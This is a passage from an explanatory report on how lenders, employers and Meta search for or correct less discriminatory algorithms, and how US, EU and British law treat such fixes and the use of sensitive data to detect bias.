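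The search also often passed over the model that later proved fairest, in more than 60% of runs with one kind of model. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should be wary of punishing a company merely because it tried and rejected a model that turned out to discriminate less. They also warn that a plaintiff who has seen the outcomes can nearly always build a model that looks perfect on past records, so a court should ask how an alternative is likely to perform on future applicants.

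Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, work out when a developer may stop. The expected benefit of one more model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. After t models, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance is no higher than

1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

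After 101 models, the chance that the next one narrows the gap is at most about 7.3%. If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, the next model can shrink it by at most 10 points, so the expected benefit is at most 0.73 points. The developer stops when that benefit is worth less than the cost of training another model.

In their experiments, the real benefit dropped much faster, to a few hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models. Training some 4 million models cost only about $165. But these were small models trained on samples of 3,000 people, and lenders may use millions of records. Black and colleagues cite a firm that found no suitable alternatives for lenders in 100 tries but found some in 300.

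All these experiments kept the original target. A hundred retrained punctuality models might differ in whom they reject, but each would still reward short commutes. Laufer and colleagues deliberately set the target aside and note that a plaintiff could challenge it separately. An organisation that reports a thorough search should therefore say whether it tried predicting a different target.

### Why a lender may decline a fairer model

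Upstart, an American company whose software assesses borrowers, agreed in 2020 to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for White ones. It then retrained the model with different subsets of the inputs and different training settings, and counted an alternative as equivalent if it performed within the current model's margin of uncertainty. Several alternatives narrowed the gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants, and at least one stayed within the stricter of the two margins the monitor used.

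Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would reduce accuracy too much. Black and colleagues consider the search a success despite this. Two of them advised the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which was a party to the agreement. The search took almost two years, and Upstart had replaced the model before the search ended.

Upstart's measure of accuracy covered the risk of default and the risk of early repayment, which reduces the interest a lender earns. Changing the early-repayment part of the objective might have altered the disparity more than changing the inputs did, but the monitor tested alternatives against Upstart's existing measure.

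*The Fair Lending Model* (2026) finds from 35 interviews that American lenders have at least minimal anti-discrimination practices, which most other industries lack. Lenders vary widely in how they test models and look for alternatives. The interviews were published in June, a month before federal rules on credit other than mortgages dropped the effects test, so they may describe more testing than lenders will do from now on.

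### Meta's correction for housing ads

Meta chose a different repair. It left its objective in place and corrected the results as they came in. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta and settled the case at the same time, alleging that Meta's software used race, sex and other protected characteristics in deciding who saw housing ads. Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to stop using a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system that would reduce skew in ad delivery.

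Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System for housing ads in January 2023. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares the mix of sex and estimated race in that audience with the mix among everyone the advertiser made eligible to see it. It estimates race from surnames and neighbourhoods, and adds random noise to protect privacy. If the two audiences differ, it changes the ad's value in later auctions. For example, a 30% boost would raise an ad's value from $0.20 to $0.26, enough to beat a rival at $0.25. According to Meta, the part of the system that sets the boost has no access to any individual's sex or race.

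The settlement limited the share of an ad's views that would have to move between groups. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep that share at or below 10% by sex for 91.7% of covered housing ads, and by race for 81%. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, confirmed that Meta met its targets.

In a 2025 audit, Imana and colleagues confirmed that the system reduces skew but criticised the settlement's metric. The metric counts views, so Meta can improve its figures by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women. It also allows levelling down, where the gap between groups narrows because the better-served group is reached less. In their tests, advertisers paid more per person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. Their own simpler method reduced skew while reaching more people in every group at a lower cost, which suggests the extra expense was avoidable.

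The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system or report on it, though people can still sue under the Fair Housing Act.

### Is closing a gap itself discrimination?

In July 2025, three years after it required Meta to correct for race, the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal funds about "unlawful proxies". Its guidance treats even a neutral criterion as unlawful if an organisation picks it to help or hurt people of a particular race or sex. On this view, a developer who changes a model because too few Black applicants pass engages in disparate treatment.

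The administration's main support is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven threw out valid exam results because of the candidates' race. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions and said that universities may not achieve the same thing by indirect means. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it held unanimously that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim. *Feeney* can also help the administration. If adopting a neutral rule because it harms a group is discriminatory, adopting one because it helps a group should be too.

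Defenders of fairer design rely on a different passage in *Ricci*, where the majority said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. New Haven took results away from particular firefighters who had studied for the exam, whereas a developer who compares models before using any of them takes nothing from anyone, since no applicant has a right to be selected for punctuality.

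A federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). A selective Virginia high school had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best students at each local middle school, partly in the hope of increasing racial diversity. The share of offers going to Asian American students fell from about 73% to 54%. The court upheld the policy, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, with two justices dissenting. The case concerned a public school's duties under the Constitution, so it doesn't settle what an employer may do under Title VII.

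The strength of each side's argument depends on where information about the group enters the design.

| What the designer does | Where group data enter | Position in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses a target that measures the purpose better | Nowhere, or only in a later check | Hardest to attack |
| Picks the fairest of several equally good models | In comparing the finished models | *Ricci*'s design passage supports it, but the administration's reasoning threatens it |
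| Trains the model with a penalty for racial gaps | In setting the weights that apply to everyone | More exposed, and largely untested in court |
| Uses different thresholds for different groups | In each person's decision | Title VII forbids it for employment tests |

The law is clearest on the last row. In 1991 Congress barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

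A rule against using group data can preserve a bias that the data would correct. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine teachers who write weaker recommendations for Black students than they deserve. Only a model with data on applicants' race could detect that Black students go on to earn better marks than other students with equally strong letters, and adjust for it. They acknowledged in 2019 that it was unclear whether this adjustment was legal, and the *Harvard* decision has since made it harder to defend in admissions.

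The administration's case is weakest when a company replaces its target with a better one. A company that switches from punctuality to graded work because it wants good workers would have the same reason to switch if both groups lived equally close to work. Even if it noticed the problem only because of a disparity, the disparity is not its reason for choosing the new target. The company should still keep its evidence about performance, because if its files contain only selection rates, a rejected applicant from group A could argue that the stated purpose was an afterthought.

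### How far European law allows preference

EU law expressly allows positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages, but the Court of Justice has limited it in hiring. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule because it still let employers choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a post to a less qualified woman.

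Software that adds points to every woman's score has the same defect as the rule in *Kalanke* and may also share the defect of the Swedish rule. A tie-break would be safer if a person then assessed each candidate individually, but employers would lose much of the speed they buy the software for.

Britain also permits a tie-break between equally qualified candidates. Cheshire Police applied it too broadly, treating all 127 applicants who had passed an interview as equal and then favouring those from under-represented groups. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against a White heterosexual man who had done well at interview. An employer would risk the same finding if it treated everyone above a model's threshold as equal and then chose by group.

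An employer that replaces a bad target with a better one and applies it to everyone does not need the positive-action exception, because nobody receives a preference. EU law may require the change if the better target would also achieve the employer's aim.

### When sensitive data may be used to correct bias

Most of these repairs require knowing or estimating which group people belong to. American credit law makes this harder because Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, although mortgage lenders must collect such data. Black and colleagues say such restrictions will have to change before lenders can search properly.

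In the EU, developers can test for gaps by sex or age under the ordinary rules of the GDPR, but its ban on using sensitive data covers ethnicity and health. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The amendments in force since July 2026 moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The legislators kept the requirement that the use be "strictly necessary", which the Commission had wanted to relax.

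An organisation that relies on the exception must meet several conditions.

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- It limits reuse of the data, protects them with strong security measures such as pseudonyms, and controls who has access.
- It does not pass them to anyone else.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
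- It records why it needed them.

A bank could therefore use applicants' ethnicity to compare a hundred candidate models, if anonymised surnames or synthetic records would not be enough. It would still need an ordinary lawful basis under the GDPR. The exception also doesn't override equality law, so the bank could not then set different thresholds for applicants of different ethnicities. British law similarly lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, but not to make decisions about particular individuals.
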